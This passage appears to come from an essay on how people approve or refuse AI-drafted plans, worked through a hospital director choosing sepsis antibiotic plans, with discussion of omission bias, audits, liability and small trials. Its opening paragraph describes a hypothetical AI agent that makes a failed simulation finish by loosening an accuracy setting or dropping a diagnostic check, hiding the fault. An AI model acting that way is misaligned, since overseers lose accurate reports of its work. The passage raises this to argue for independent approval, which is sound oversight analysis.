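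An AI agent can hide a problem unintentionally. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening an accuracy setting or dropping a diagnostic check, which would also hide the evidence that something was wrong. DeBardeleben proposes that whatever proposes an action should never be its only approver and auditor.

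### What happens if she refuses everything

If the director gets no forecast of what would happen if she approved nothing, she will find 12 deaths in the file for plan A and none in the file for refusing. A report like davidad's second one would let her compare yearly totals of 22 sepsis-related deaths under plan A, 24 under plan B, 27 under plan C and 30 if she refused everything.

This probably won't do much to lower λ, since participants in the flu experiments knew how many children would die without the vaccine and many were still reluctant to give it. The forecast may help more with blame, since the director could point to it after a death under plan A. But anyone who wants a plan approved has a reason to exaggerate the harm of doing nothing, so the forecast should come from a system that drafted none of the plans. A single total also doesn't show that plan A kills some patients who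 would otherwise have lived, and those patients are entitled to know about the risk.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for people who oppose changing some quantity. The test asks the opponent to consider a change in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is best, and if she can't, she may well have a status quo bias. A director who won't let doctors give antibiotics more freely should therefore ask whether they should give fewer than they do now. She may have a good answer, such as that doctors have spent years adjusting the present rules, or that the change would cause problems of its own.

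She can also imagine that the hospitals have followed plan A for years and somebody now proposes stopping. With a λ of 2 she would refuse that too, just as she would leave on sale a drug she would not have approved. If she believes on reflection that causing a death is worse than allowing one, she can accept both refusals, and the test can't show that she is wrong.

Such exercises may not help. In the OMIT tests, which are the closest evidence, language models became more biased when asked to imagine the default reversed. The models had already given a tentative answer, so it may be safer to put the two questions to different people, or to ask both before the director has taken a position.

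### Looking back at refusals

An open agency could log the forecasts for every plan along with the director's answer and her reasons. The log would make mistaken rejections easier to trace and, after fifty or so decisions, would roughly show her threshold for approval. If she usually accepts plans that prevent more than twice as many deaths as they cause, and refuses the rest, her λ is about 2. The results of the plans she approved would then show whether she needs to be so cautious. Her caution would be justified if they delivered about half the benefits forecast. This comparison is a little unfair to the planners, because she approved the plans with the most flattering forecasts.

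*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in radiology. Software records the diagnoses, a senior radiologist audits them, and other staff monitor the AI's performance over longer periods. But the paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces harm from the AI system, and by that measure alone, an overseer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The most demanding kind of oversight it describes avoids this problem because it also requires people to trust the AI when it is working well. Auditors would need to hold the hospital director to that standard.

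Keeping records can itself become a burden. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts made expert agencies accountable by requiring records and reasons, but that these requirements accumulated and led to delay, cost and defensive paperwork. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page preamble although the law requires a "concise general statement". If the director had to write such a document for every approval and rejection, she would probably put off both.

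An audit of a random sample of decisions would cost less. Caputo's related proposal is that courts should defer to an agency that has properly audited its AI tools. One audit of a tool can serve many decisions, so the cost grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

Auditors could judge the director's reasoning before anyone knows the results, as in the experiments on process accountability, so that bad luck doesn't count against her. But they might check the form and ignore the judgement. According to Caputo, courts increasingly relied on procedure because they could not easily follow the science. A hospital's auditors might do the same if they cannot easily follow an AI's forecasts.

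### Who answers for the harm

The director's personal penalty would fall if the hospital group, instead of the director, answered for deaths under an approved plan. If the penalty fell from five to one, plan B would score 3 and she would approve it even without plan C on the list. Kentucky's judges seem to have reacted this way when some of the blame for releasing defendants shifted to the state's recommendations.

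DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be liable for what their AI systems do, but thinks liability helps only if it leads them to put controls in place before a system acts. Otherwise it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

Liability can also make the hospital group reluctant to allow approval. A group that must pay for the 12 deaths plan A would cause, but not for the 20 it would prevent, has good reason to forbid the director to approve it, like the drug company that the judges imagined running. The group could avoid this by setting itself a target for total sepsis deaths, so that refusing the plan would affect the figures its managers are responsible for.

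A director with nothing to lose might also stop reading the plans, much as software developers approve nearly every command their coding agents propose. The group could protect her from blame for honest mistakes but still hold her responsible for approving a plan she hadn't read. That would be fair only if she had enough time to read it. Gaube and colleagues warn against making overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

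### Trying a plan in a few hospitals

A small trial that the hospitals can stop limits the harm from a mistaken approval and replaces some of the forecast with actual results. The designers of open agencies favour this approach. Drexler wants AI systems to act in small steps under independent monitoring, and Dalrymple wants each system to have a backup to switch to when its safety proof fails. DeBardeleben would give an AI system less authority the more it can change and the harder its actions are to undo.

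If one of the ten hospitals tried plan A for a year, it would expect about 2.2 deaths instead of 3, a difference that random variation would easily obscure. If five hospitals used the plan and five did not, the two groups would expect 11 and 15 deaths a year, and a typical result would take about six years to stand out from chance. In that time, about 24 patients whom the plan would have saved would die in the five hospitals without it.

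A small trial is much better at catching disasters. If plan A really caused 60 deaths a year instead of 12, the trial hospital would see about six deaths from allergic reactions and gut infections instead of the one forecast, and it could stop. A trial can reassure a director who fears a catastrophe, but it can't show within a year whether the plan is slightly better than doing nothing. If she demands that kind of proof, the trial becomes another way to put off the decision.

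Many small steps also require many small approvals, which people may start to give without much thought. One way to avoid this is to agree beforehand how many deaths from side effects would stop the trial, and to let it run without further approvals unless that number is reached.

The hospitals also have to decide what happens after the trial if the director does nothing. Omission bias will favour that default, so they should choose it carefully. It makes sense to let the plan continue if any serious harm would have shown up during the trial. If the harm could take years to appear, as it might with bacteria that slowly become resistant to antibiotics, the safer default is to let the plan lapse.
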